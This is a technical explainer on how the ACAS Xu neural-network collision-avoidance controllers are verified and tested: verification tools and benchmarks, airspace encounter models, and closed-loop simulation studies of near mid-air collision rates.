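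The ACAS Xu benchmark still uses the ten properties. It now checks the first four on all 45 networks, bringing the total to 186 instances, and allows 116 seconds for each. Reluplex took 50 hours to check property 6 alone. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. That figure and the ranking cover 24 benchmarks, most unrelated to aircraft, so they don't show how well each tool did on ACAS Xu.

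The leading tools use linear bounds. In the hand-worked example, with x between −1 and 1, the output of a never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and the output of b never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y can't exceed 1, which proves the property y < 1.5 without any splits. When such bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem and tries again, using a graphics processor to handle many pieces at once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines several of these techniques, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

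Two other entrants, NNV and nnenum, use star sets. A star set describes a region by a centre, a few direction vectors, and linear limits on how far one can move along them. Applying a layer's weighted sums to a star set gives exactly another star set. At a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, the tool cuts the set in two, leaves the positive part unchanged, and sets that neuron's value to zero in the other part. After the last layer, the pieces together contain every output the network can produce for the input region, and the tool checks whether any piece contains a forbidden output. To avoid too many cuts, both tools can also use larger, simpler sets that enclose the exact ones. The property holds if these larger sets contain no forbidden outputs; otherwise, a finer analysis is needed to decide.

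The best tools can now check the ten properties with little difficulty, and people are making harder problems from the same networks. Relusplitter, a 2026 benchmark, rewrites the networks in existing instances, including some from ACAS Xu, so that each computes the same function but has fewer neurons whose state is easy to determine. A new specification format allows a property to compare several runs of a network, or several networks. The 2026 competition included two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems in that format.

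### How much of a region violates the property

A network gets the verdict "fails" whether one input in a billion in the region gives a forbidden advisory or half of them do. The 35 failures of property 2 could be of either kind. The fraction of the region that violates the property is more informative, and it can be computed from an exact star-set analysis because each final piece can be traced back to the inputs that produced it. NNV can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs in this way.

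In the hand-worked example, if x ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is y < 0.5, the cut at neuron a gives two pieces. The violating inputs run from 0.5 to 1 in one piece and from −1 to −0.5 in the other. Their combined length is 1 out of 2, so half the region violates the property. For an ACAS Xu network, the pieces are flat-sided solids in five dimensions, and the tester adds up the volumes of the violating parts. The work increases with the number of pieces, which can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. An exact measurement has to process every piece, while a yes-or-no check can stop at the first counterexample.

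When a large share of inputs cause violations, random sampling estimates that share with less computation. If 10,000 random inputs include 200 violations, the share is about 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. If the share were one in a million, a sample of that size would usually contain no violations, and the tester couldn't distinguish the share from zero.

The violating share, like the rate of disagreement with the table, weights all inputs equally, so it is not the probability of a wrong advisory in flight. It is most useful for comparing two versions of a network on the same region, for example before and after retraining.

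### When a proof may be wrong

A proof that depends on millions of rounded calculations can be wrong. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, the steps in which simplex rearranges its equations, it substitutes the current values into the original equations and measures the accumulated error. If the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the current equations from the originals. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer, so the 130 proofs in their results are conditional on rounding not having changed the outcome.

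A counterexample is easier to trust because anyone can run the network on it, but close to a boundary the result can depend on the software. Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a violation that existed only within the tolerance. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The reference calculation is rounded, so borderline cases may still come out differently on another machine.

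Programming errors in the verification tools are a separate risk. In the main track of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had 1. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The judges can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so two benchmarks now include problems whose answers or hidden counterexamples the organisers already know. A longer-term goal is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

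The processor on board the aircraft may also round differently from the computer that ran the proof, which can change the advisory when the best scores are nearly equal. A tester can allow for this by proving a stronger property. For property 3, the score for clear of conflict would have to exceed the best score by more than the largest possible rounding error. This doesn't work for a region that contains a boundary between two advisories, because the two advisories' scores are equal at the boundary.

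## Where do the encounter scenarios come from?

Most large closed-loop tests draw their scenarios from an encounter model, a probability model of how two aircraft move in the last minute or so before they pass each other. Testers also use recorded traffic, hand-built cases, and starting states sampled uniformly from the controller's operating range. The same controller can have very different failure rates on scenarios from different sources, and only some of those rates measure risk in flight.

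Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009) explain in *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* that near misses are too rare for testers to simply replay real ones, so model builders have to generalise from the few on record. Two earlier models, used to test TCAS, were based on only 1,683 and 2,387 recorded encounters.

### From radar tracks to probability tables

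The best-documented American encounter model comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how the laboratory built it from nine months of data from more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours.

They first searched the tracks for close approaches, with a test that imitates the one TCAS uses to declare a threat. A pair of aircraft qualifies if the two are already close both horizontally and vertically, or will be within 20 to 40 seconds, depending on altitude. A coarse version of the test found 5,156,995 candidates, and the full test plus checks on data quality left 943,386. They then removed pairs in which both aircraft flew by visual rules, which a separate model covers, leaving 599,794. Finally, they discarded 51,984 encounters in special-use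 airspace such as military zones, 125,003 formation flights and 10,940 approaches to parallel runways, which left 411,867 encounters.

Radar records each aircraft's position only once every 5 to 12 seconds, so the team next deleted impossible jumps, smoothed the tracks and interpolated a position for every second. They then described each encounter with 16 variables. Six are the altitude layer, the class of airspace, the horizontal and vertical distances at closest approach, the angle between the headings, and whether the second aircraft is ahead or behind. The other ten are five for each aircraft: its category, speed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. The team sorted each continuous variable into a few bins, for example speed in steps of 100 knots.

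Finally, the team fitted two Bayesian networks to the binned data. A Bayesian network, which is unrelated to a neural network, is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it and a probability table for every variable. One network describes the starting situation. The other, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities of each turn rate and vertical rate in the next second, given the current ones. The arrows capture links between variables, such as the fact that real aircraft rarely combine a very fast climb with a very fast turn. More arrows capture more of these links but require more data to fill the tables, so the team used a statistical score to choose among candidate diagrams.

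### One encounter, drawn step by step

The counts below come from the 2008 report. The values introduced by "suppose" are invented, but the model could produce them.

1. The model draws an altitude layer. Of the 411,867 recorded encounters, 28,204 took place between 10,000 and 18,000 ft, so it picks that layer about 7% of the time. Suppose it does.
2. It draws an airspace class from the table for that layer. Here 97% of the encounters were outside the controlled zones around airports, so suppose this one is too.
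3. It draws the other starting variables in the same way. Suppose the first aircraft flies at 300 knots and descends at 700 ft per minute, while the second flies level at 250 knots. Their paths cross at right angles, and at closest approach the second aircraft is ahead of the first, 0.3 nautical miles (about 1,820 ft) away and 60 ft lower.
4. For every second of flight, it draws new turn and vertical rates. In this layer, an aircraft descending at 400 to 1,000 ft per minute has a 96.2% chance of staying in that range for the next second, a 2.7% chance of levelling off and a 1.1% chance of descending faster. Suppose the first aircraft levels off after 25 seconds and neither aircraft turns.
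5. It places the aircraft by working backwards from closest approach. If the first aircraft is then heading north and the second east, only two positions for the second give a minimum distance of 0.3 nautical miles. The one ahead is about 1,170 ft north and 1,400 ft east of the first aircraft. Running both tracks back 40 seconds puts the aircraft 4.3 nautical miles apart horizontally and about 350 ft vertically.

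The simulator can now run this encounter with and without the controller. Without the controller, the aircraft pass more than 500 ft apart horizontally, so there is no near mid-air collision (NMAC). But if the first aircraft turned right by only about 7 degrees near the start, it would be on a collision course. The test needs encounters like this one, which are harmless without the controller, to reveal induced NMACs, meaning those the controller causes.

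To use the encounter on the 45 networks, the tester also has to compute τ, the time until the aircraft are within 100 ft of each other vertically. At the start of the descent, τ is about 22 seconds.

### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

The encounter above is correlated, meaning that both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A transponder is a radio that answers radar with an identity code and usually an altitude. An air traffic controller may already have told one aircraft to turn or level off, so the two aircraft's movements are related and the model has to sample them jointly.

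In an uncorrelated encounter, no one has intervened, because either one aircraft has no transponder or both are flying by visual rules without help from air traffic control. The model draws the two tracks independently and combines them, as if the aircraft had come close by chance.

Aircraft without transponders are hard to model because most radars cannot measure their altitude. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) instead uses four weeks of 2010 tracks from small aircraft whose transponders were sending code 1200, the standard code for visual flight without a controller's help. An earlier comparison with radar returns from aircraft without transponders supports this substitution for ordinary powered aircraft, but the substitution doesn't work for most gliders, balloons and ultralights. The Lincoln team modeled those using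 more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks that pilots had uploaded to websites, often for competitions. These tracks show how gliders fly, though they may mainly represent keen pilots, and they cannot be used to estimate how often another aircraft would meet a glider.

An unmanned aircraft may meet both kinds of traffic, so Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues consider both models necessary for a complete evaluation. A tester who wants one overall figure must then decide how much weight to give each kind.

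Under either model, a failure rate is the probability of an NMAC given that an encounter has begun. Multiplying it by the number of encounters per flight hour gives the number of NMACs per flight hour. In the 2008 data, aircraft in contact with air traffic control had a national average of about 0.02 encounters per flight hour. At that rate, if one encounter in 10,000 ended in an NMAC, there would be about two NMACs per million flight hours.

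### The European model

CREME is a model of European traffic adapted from the Lincoln design. The changes include grouping aircraft by performance. Its data come from over 12 million flight hours of radar tracks from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how CREME was used to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS.

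CREME also deals with a flaw in the American data. Some recorded aircraft were already following TCAS advisories, so their tracks include avoiding manoeuvres that make a new controller's task easier in a test. The Lincoln team could not tell which aircraft these were. It expected this to cause little bias, because US pilots seldom responded to advisories and many would have manoeuvred anyway after seeing the other aircraft. For CREME, EUROCONTROL removed the effect of an advisory wherever the radar had recorded the message that TCAS sends when it issues one.

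CREME has two versions, and their failure rates aren't directly comparable. In the safety version, every pair of aircraft would pass within 500 ft horizontally if nothing intervened. In the other version, meant for studying alerts in ordinary traffic, the limit is five nautical miles. The same controller will therefore have a much higher NMAC rate on the safety version. The risk ratio is less sensitive to the choice of version because its denominator changes too. But on the safety version it can still miss induced NMACs, because that version leaves out every encounter in which the aircraft would have passed more than 500 ft apart horizontally, including the one followed above.

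According to EUROCONTROL, the simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or roughly 2,500 hours for each hour recorded. The extra hours reduce the random error in the estimate but add no information about how aircraft behave.

### Recorded traffic

Replaying recorded encounters avoids most modelling assumptions. EUROCONTROL did this alongside CREME, using real close encounters in which TCAS, ACAS Xa or both issued an advisory in simulation. The set is suitable for comparing alerts, but it cannot reveal a danger that both systems missed, because it excludes encounters in which neither issued an advisory.

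For aircraft that are not yet flying, testers can combine planned flights with recorded traffic. *Encounter Generation, Simulation, and Analysis* (Adami, Calhoun and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA study that did this for ACAS Xr, a related system for helicopters and air taxis. The team combined planned routes for cargo drones and air taxis in southern California with 21 days of real traffic recorded there in 2017. The planned and recorded aircraft rarely met when flights kept their true departure times, so the team started all the flights at the same moment and kept every pair that came within five nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 ft vertically. This gave about 3.5 million air-taxi encounters and, by the team's count, about 7 million cargo-drone encounters, although the five cargo sets they list total 6.3 million.

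The routes and speeds in such a set are realistic, but the timing that brings the aircraft together is artificial. A failure rate measured on this set is the share of these constructed encounters that end in an NMAC, and the number of encounters per flight hour has to come from another source. The recorded aircraft also did not react to the drone. No controller had separated the two, so the pairs resemble uncorrelated encounters even if the recorded aircraft was under air traffic control at the time.

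The planned routes also affect the result. The air-taxi and morning cargo sets used the same 21 days of recorded traffic. With no avoidance system acting, apparently about one air-taxi encounter in 975 was a near mid-air collision (NMAC), compared with one in 2,900 in the morning cargo set.

### Hand-built cases and uniform sampling

Engineers also construct difficult encounters by hand. Katz and colleagues describe varying the vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to create worst cases, and they note how hard it is to think of every difficult case. Flight tests also use scripted encounters, since real aircraft must stay safely apart. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 of them in two major tests. If a controller fails 30 of 100 hand-built cases, the 30% depends on which cases the engineers chose and is not an estimate of risk. Engineers can still study each failure as a counterexample and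 rerun the same cases to check whether a new version of the controller has fixed an old fault.

Uniform sampling needs no traffic data. For the 45 networks, the tester draws the five inputs evenly from their operating ranges and picks τ and the previous advisory at random. The failure rate is then the share of the operating range where the controller fails, and it depends on how the tester defines "evenly". Drawing the distance evenly between 0 and 60,760 ft puts 13% of intruders within 8,000 ft of the ownship. Scattering the intruders evenly over the map puts fewer than 2% there, because most of the area is farther away. If a controller failed in every encounter within 8,000 ft and in no others, the first method would give a failure rate more than seven times as high as the second.

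In most uniform samples, the aircraft also never come close to each other. If the distance is drawn uniformly and both aircraft fly straight, an intruder that starts outside 500 ft has about a 1.3% chance of later coming within it. Another 0.8% of intruders start inside 500 ft, where no controller could help.

Uniform sampling has the advantage of reaching states that traffic rarely or never produces. The Lincoln correlated model draws starting speeds of 50 to 600 knots, or about 84 to 1,013 ft/s, while the networks accept speeds up to 1,200 ft/s. Properties 1 and 2 from the previous section apply only when the ownship is flying faster than the model's top starting speed, so almost all the counterexamples that Reluplex found are states the model would hardly ever generate. Failures in those states add almost nothing to the risk in today's traffic, but they refute a claim that the controller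 is safe over its whole operating range.

Uniform sampling can still miss a small fault. A fault confined to a hundredth of the range of each of the five inputs fills one ten-billionth of the input space, so even a million samples would almost certainly miss it.

### How model builders test the fit

A good test of an encounter model is to compare it with the radar data on a property its builders did not model explicitly. The Lincoln correlated model has no variable for whether the two aircraft cross in altitude. They crossed in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and in 11.42% of 10,000 encounters sampled from the model. The aircraft were already close 40 seconds before closest approach in 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the sampled ones. Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that the model is realistic.

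The agreement is close enough for most purposes, but both differences are about three times the random error expected from 10,000 samples, so they are probably real. The second matters more because TCAS is known to have trouble with slow approaches, and the model produces them about 1.6 times as often as they occur in the radar data.

The builders also checked the filter that selects encounters. In 52 days of data from a single radar, they found 23 TCAS advisories with usable tracks for both aircraft, and the filter had caught 20 of these encounters. Of the three it missed, one was at the edge of radar coverage, one involved aircraft that passed five nautical miles apart, and one involved an aircraft that had switched off its transponder to join a formation.

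EUROCONTROL checked that CREME's encounters were operationally realistic, that their distributions resembled those of recorded encounters, and that they produced safety results similar to those from an older European model. The French company Egis Avia and Lincoln Laboratory examined sample sets with their own simulators.

These tests provide little information about the encounters that matter most, those with very small miss distances. The smallest bin for horizontal miss distance in the Lincoln correlated model runs from 0 to 0.1 nautical miles (608 ft), and the model spreads encounters evenly within it. How often aircraft would pass 100 ft apart rather than 500 ft apart therefore depends on that assumption rather than on measured data.

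### What the samples leave out

One problem with encounter models is that their data become outdated. In their 2009 paper, Kochenderfer and colleagues criticised the existing US models for being more than ten years old and missing changes such as the growth of regional jets. Their own correlated data are now 18 years old. EUROCONTROL defended using 2015–2016 data partly by arguing that the pandemic had kept traffic in 2022 at a similar level, but this argument weakens as traffic grows. It also recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, since no model could include risks that had not yet appeared.

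For ACAS Xu, a bigger problem is that the 2008 data contain few unmanned aircraft, if any. The builders expect the correlated model to remain valid if unmanned aircraft file flight plans and obey air traffic control as crewed ones do. Otherwise the tester has to adjust it. Replacing one aircraft's speed with a drone's would break the links between variables and could, for example, put a slow light aircraft at an airliner's altitude. One remedy is to keep sampling until the model produces an encounter with the required speed, then use the rest of that encounter. For entirely new types such as air taxis, there may be too little data to use these methods, and according to Katz and colleagues the builders must then rely on expert knowledge. The accuracy of a failure rate from such a model depends on the accuracy of the experts' guesses.

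Filtering leaves the correlated model with no encounters below 1,000 ft above the ground, no formation flights and no parallel approaches, so a controller could fail in all of these situations without affecting its measured failure rate. Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues report that no model covers encounters between two aircraft flying under instrument rules over the open ocean, beyond radar range.

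The time window matters for ACAS Xu in particular. The correlated model normally starts 40 seconds before closest approach. In the encounter described above, the aircraft were by then already well inside the networks' range of ten nautical miles, so a test starting there would skip the networks' first decisions. Bak and Tran's counterexample with the slow ownship lasts about a minute, which is too long for the window. The 2013 uncorrelated model is valid for about 300 seconds, which is long enough for most approaches.

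The Lincoln models' frequencies for very rare combinations come from a rule chosen by the builders, not from traffic. The models add one to every count in their tables so that no combination has zero probability. For example, the radar data include no encounters in class D airspace (the zones around smaller airports with control towers) between 10,000 and 18,000 ft, yet the correlated model gives class D a probability of 1 in 28,208 in that layer.

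### Which models and sets are public

Anyone testing a controller can start with the Lincoln models, whose probability tables are public. Katz and colleagues point to a GitHub collection called Airspace-Encounter-Models that holds many of them. Lincoln Laboratory also offers software that generates encounters and 50 worked examples for checking a new simulator. It does not distribute the full database of radar tracks used to fit the 2008 model, so outsiders can sample from that model but cannot refit it.

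The other sets are harder to obtain. EUROCONTROL gave sample encounters to the two organisations that checked CREME, but this was not a public release. Adami and colleagues published their selection rules but not the encounters, so rebuilding the set requires both the planned routes and the recorded traffic. Uniform samples are the easiest to reproduce, since the operating ranges, sampling rule and random seed are enough to recreate every case.

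## What happens when the controller is run through millions of encounters?

Roughly one in 10,000 simulated encounters modelled on real traffic still ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when a neural controller flies the aircraft. The rate is about one in 88,000 when the starting states are sampled uniformly and the sensors are perfect. Perfect sensors explain only part of the difference, because almost all uniformly sampled flights would end harmlessly even without a controller.

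### The simulation loop

A simulator advances each encounter one second at a time:

1. Draw an encounter, which gives the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft and the intruder's later movements. Set the previous advisory to clear of conflict.
2. Compute the five network inputs from the current positions, headings and speeds.
3. Select one of the 45 networks from the previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.
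4. Run the network and take the advisory with the lowest score.
5. Turn the ownship at the advised rate for one second and move the intruder along its own path.
6. Update τ.
7. Record an NMAC if the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and τ is zero.
8. Otherwise return to step 2, until the aircraft are safely past each other.

A test with sensor noise adds random errors in step 2, and a test with a pilot model delays or weakens the turn in step 5.

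Bak and Tran move the aircraft with a standard model of turning flight at constant speed:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot{\varphi} = u$$

Here v is the speed, φ is the heading measured anticlockwise from the x axis, and u is the turn rate, which is 0, ±1.5 or ±3 degrees per second, with left turns positive. Because u stays constant for the whole second, the equations have an exact solution. With u in radians per second, the position one second later is

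$$x_1 = x_0 + \frac{v}{u}\left[\sin(\varphi_0+u) - \sin\varphi_0\right], \qquad y_1 = y_0 - \frac{v}{u}\left[\cos(\varphi_0+u) - \cos\varphi_0\right]$$

In straight flight, the aircraft moves v feet along its heading. The Pythagorean theorem gives the distance ρ, the bearing θ is the direction to the intruder minus the ownship's heading, and ψ is the difference between the two headings.

One of Bak and Tran's published flights leads to an NMAC. One second before the simulator records it, the ownship is flying at 140.4 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113.2 ft/s, at the same altitude. The intruder is 764.9 ft away, almost directly behind, on a heading 11.66 degrees to the right of the ownship's, and the network advises a strong right turn. With the ownship starting at the origin and heading along the x axis, the intruder moves from (−764, −26) to (326, −251) during that second, while the ownship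 moves only to (140, −4). This leaves them 309 ft apart, which the simulator records as an NMAC. Their closest approach, about 200 ft, came a quarter of a second earlier, between two of the simulator's checks.

Small details of the loop affect the results. Bak and Tran's simulator rounds τ to the nearest of the nine values that have networks. They list one of those values as 50 seconds, but *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) lists it as 40. This difference changes which network is used when τ is between 30 and 35 seconds or between 50 and 55 seconds, so repeating these tests with changing altitude requires checking which value the networks were trained on.

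### Encounters modelled on traffic

In 2016, Julian and colleagues connected their controllers to an existing simulator and ran each one through more than 1.5 million three-dimensional encounters with sensor noise. The encounters came from an airspace encounter model, and each had a weight for its relative probability. The reported NMAC rate is therefore a weighted average rather than a plain count:

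$$P(\text{NMAC}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i n_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here w is the weight of an encounter, and n is 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. Weights let testers simulate dangerous encounters far more often than they occur in real traffic without inflating the final probability.

This evaluation tested the single large network, although later papers often cite it as a test of the 45 small ones. The 45 small networks went through a separate set of 10 million encounters, which Julian and colleagues reported in 2018 together with a revised table.

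| Encounters | Controller | P(NMAC) | P(Alert) | P(Reversal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | original table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| 1.5 million | single large network | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.69% |
| 10 million | revised table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, first version | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, second version | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.0% | 4.35% |
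| 10 million | 45 networks, final version | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The large network had 18% fewer NMACs than the table, or about 191 against 232 if all encounters were weighted equally. It also alerted slightly less often, so more frequent alerts do not explain the improvement. One of the tables compressed by folding had an NMAC rate almost as low, at 1.296 × 10⁻⁴, but it achieved this by alerting more often, in 65% of encounters.

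The researchers warn against reading too much into the lower alert rate, because their encounter set concentrates on near misses and a network that alerts earlier may produce more needless alerts in ordinary traffic.

Simulating the 45 networks exposed faults that the researchers traced to the training data. When a turn advisory is active and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if they flew straight, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" so that the alert does not end too early. This penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a zone, and a small network approximates such jumps poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to apply it to the network's output instead, which cut the NMAC rate by 15%. For the final version, they also accounted for the adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight, and the rate fell by another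 7%.

The final version's NMAC rate is only 1.4% below the table's, a difference that could be chance. It still reverses its turns more often than the table does. These networks also had slightly smaller layers than the public ones that other researchers test, so the public networks' rates may differ.

An encounter can fail because the sensors gave the controller wrong data, because the intruder turned too late for any controller to respond, or because the controller chose a bad maneuver. A failure rate of one in 10,000 doesn't separate these causes. Bak and Tran ruled out the first two by simulating perfect sensors and intruders that fly straight.

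### Uniform samples with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million encounters, the same number as the 2016 evaluation, and repeated the test 100 times with new random samples. Each encounter began with the intruder between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away, just outside the networks' range. They drew the bearing, relative heading and both speeds uniformly from the full operating range.

With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe flights on average, or about 1,700 across all 150 million flights. Bak and Tran do not report how many there would have been without the controller, but that number can be estimated from geometry. If neither aircraft turns, an intruder that starts about 62,000 ft away has a 0.26% chance of passing within 500 ft, so a batch would contain nearly 3,900 NMACs. By this estimate, the networks reduced NMACs by more than 99%.

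That reduction is much larger than the one ICAO requires, but the comparison is unfair because straight-flying intruders and perfect sensors make the task far easier than the conditions under which ICAO's limit applies. The NMAC count is probably also too low, because once-a-second checks fail to detect about a fifth of NMACs if aircraft pass each other at 1,000 ft/s with miss distances spread evenly below 500 ft.

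In Bak and Tran's unsafe flights, the intruder averaged 997.8 ft/s (591 knots) and the ownship 133.4 ft/s (79 knots), although their text reverses this and describes the failures as mostly slow intruders and fast ownships. A slow ownship cannot move far before a fast intruder arrives, and the intruder can catch it from any direction, including from behind. Such pairs are probably rare in traffic, although a slow, high-altitude drone could meet an airliner with a similar difference in speed.

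At least one of the published statistics on intruder speed must also be wrong. Bak and Tran give a minimum of 927.6 ft/s and a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s. Speeds between 927.6 and the networks' limit of 1,200 ft/s, with an average of 997.8, cannot have a standard deviation above about 119. The error does not change the pattern, since their proof attempts also ran into trouble mainly when the ownship was slow and the intruder fast.

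When the aircraft started at different altitudes and τ counted down, a batch contained 0.07 unsafe flights on average, or about seven in 150 million. Most of this drop from 17.07 comes from how the test defines an NMAC. The aircraft must be within 500 ft horizontally at the single check, when τ reaches zero, and Bak and Tran drew the starting value of τ from a range of 135 seconds. This timing requirement alone would reduce the average to about 0.13. With only seven failures, the remaining difference could easily be chance, so the result is poor evidence that the networks are safer when altitude is changing.

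The random runs also missed whole types of failure. In 150 million flights at equal altitude, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than 452.3 ft/s, yet Bak and Tran's backward search from collision states found one at 881.6 ft/s.

### Turning intruders in the 2023 benchmark

Sheikhi and Bak turned this kind of simulation into a public benchmark with eight tests of one million flights each. Each test randomizes some variables and fixes the others. The published table headings give the failure rates as percentages, but the captions call them collisions per million. Only percentages make sense, because 0.2333 per million would be a fraction of one flight in a million-flight test. The table here converts the rates to NMACs per million flights, with both aircraft at the same altitude. In the last two columns, the intruder turns at a constant rate throughout the flight, and the numbers are for left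 and right turns.

| Test | What varies | Straight intruder | Weak turn | Strong turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | starting position | 2,333 | 10,607 / 0 | 3,685 / 5,135 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 1,924 / 2,210 | 5,203 / 9,920 |
| T3 | relative heading | 2,258 | 5,347 / 4,785 | 21,898 / 18,466 |
| T4 | position, heading | 687 | 4,414 / 2,794 | 2,125 / 1,725 |
| T5 | position, intruder speed | 258 | 1,038 / 1,404 | 2,597 / 1,357 |
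| T6 | both speeds, heading | 22 | 1,067 / 1,064 | 1,680 / 1,333 |
| T7 | position, both speeds | 4 | 940 / 764 | 766 / 0.9 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 | 583 / 599 | 411 / 450 |

(The 0.9 in T7 cannot be a count of flights, so the published figure is presumably a misprint.)

T8 with a straight intruder is nearly the same experiment as Bak and Tran's, and its 8 NMACs per million agree with their 11.4 within random error. T1 tests the same networks with the ownship's speed fixed at 111 ft/s and the intruder's at 1,019 ft/s, and 2,333 flights per million end in an NMAC. If the starting positions are spread evenly around the ownship, about 2,600 per million would end in one with neither aircraft turning. At these speeds, therefore, about as many NMACs occur with the networks as without them, even though the networks prevent nearly all NMACs on average.

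Changing altitude again made failures very rare. Six of the eight tests with an intruder flying straight had no failures, and the other two had three and five per million encounters.

When every variable is random and the intruder turns, the NMAC rate is 50 to 75 times as high as when the intruder flies straight. Part of the reason may be that the intruder keeps circling. At 1,200 ft/s, a constant strong turn traces a circle about 46,000 ft across, so an intruder that starts 60,760 ft away can't reach the ownship unless the ownship flies into the area where the intruder is circling. Few real aircraft would circle for a whole encounter. The increase shows that tests with intruders that fly straight can greatly understate the failure rate, but it is not an estimate of the rate in real traffic.

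Sheikhi and Bak also propose tests with position errors of 100 ft, slightly inaccurate turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second, and they supply a detailed model of an F-16 fighter. But the runs they report use only perfect sensors and the simple turning model.

### Sensor errors and pilots

Julian and colleagues included sensor noise when they evaluated the compressed networks, but they do not describe a pilot model. More detailed figures exist for TCAS II, the system airliners now use, and for ACAS Xa. Neither system advises turns or uses a neural network, so the effects may differ in size for the 45 networks.

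Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, compared two ways of simulating these systems at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. A deterministic simulation runs each encounter once, with perfect sensors and a pilot who responds in a standard way. A Monte Carlo simulation runs each encounter many times and draws new errors each time. Stroeve generated sets of 50,000 encounters and ran each one 20 times, for a million runs per set. For ACAS Xa, a million runs took almost seven hours on an eight-core computer, compared with 20 minutes for the deterministic version.

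The standard pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds for a changed advisory. In the encounters below, aircraft turn and change their climb or descent rate, and every encounter would be an NMAC without the system. The figures are NMACs per 10,000 encounters.

| Conditions | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| perfect sensors, standard pilots | 31 | 20 |
| sensor errors, standard pilots | 39 | 34 |
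| sensor errors, pilots vary in delay and strength of response | 46 | 49 |
| the same, but pilots ignore 10% of first advisories and usually follow a later one | 76 | 95 |
| the same, but 10% of pilots ignore every advisory | 195 | 211 |
| sensor errors, one aircraft never responds | 333 | 398 |

Under ideal conditions, ACAS Xa has over a third fewer NMACs than TCAS II. With sensor errors its advantage shrinks to 13%, and once pilot response varies, it has slightly more NMACs than TCAS II. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa to simulations that left out some of these errors. Even with varying pilot response, ACAS Xa still has fewer NMACs when the aircraft only turn or only change their vertical rate. The encounters are artificial, all at about 12,000 ft, and the ACAS Xa software was a development version. But the comparison shows that a ranking from ideal simulations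 may not hold in realistic ones.

Pilot behaviour matters more than the choice of system. However, much of the increase to about 200 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) comes from assuming that each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory. Both crews then ignore them in 1% of encounters, which accounts for 100 of the NMACs.

Stroeve also simulated close passes that would not have been NMACs without the system. In these encounters, ACAS Xa induced 4.9 NMACs per 10,000 and TCAS II induced 3.4. When these rates are combined with the second row of the table, ACAS Xa has fewer total NMACs only if such passes are less than about 3.4 times as common as real NMAC encounters.

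Validation studies often save computation by using a shortcut instead of Monte Carlo simulation. They run each encounter once, add a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance, and calculate the chance that the true distance was below 100 ft. This shortcut underestimated NMAC risk by 5–7% for TCAS II and 9–39% for ACAS Xa, excluding straight-flight encounters, which had almost no NMACs to compare.

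The shortcut fails because an early sensor error can change the advisories themselves. In one encounter, only one pilot responded to TCAS II. In one run, that pilot received advisories to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 ft apart vertically. In another run with different sensor errors, the same pilot received an advisory to descend faster, and they passed 53 ft apart. Of 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in an NMAC with TCAS II and 5 with ACAS Xa. A correction at the end of the flight cannot reproduce this effect, because an error of a few dozen feet can change the separation by more than 1,000 ft.

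However, adding sensor errors can also reduce the number of NMACs. For ACAS Xa in the encounters with turns and vertical changes, altimeter errors alone led to 40 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, but adding errors in distance and bearing lowered the number to 34. The extra errors changed the timing and type of some advisories, and these changes prevented more NMACs than they caused.

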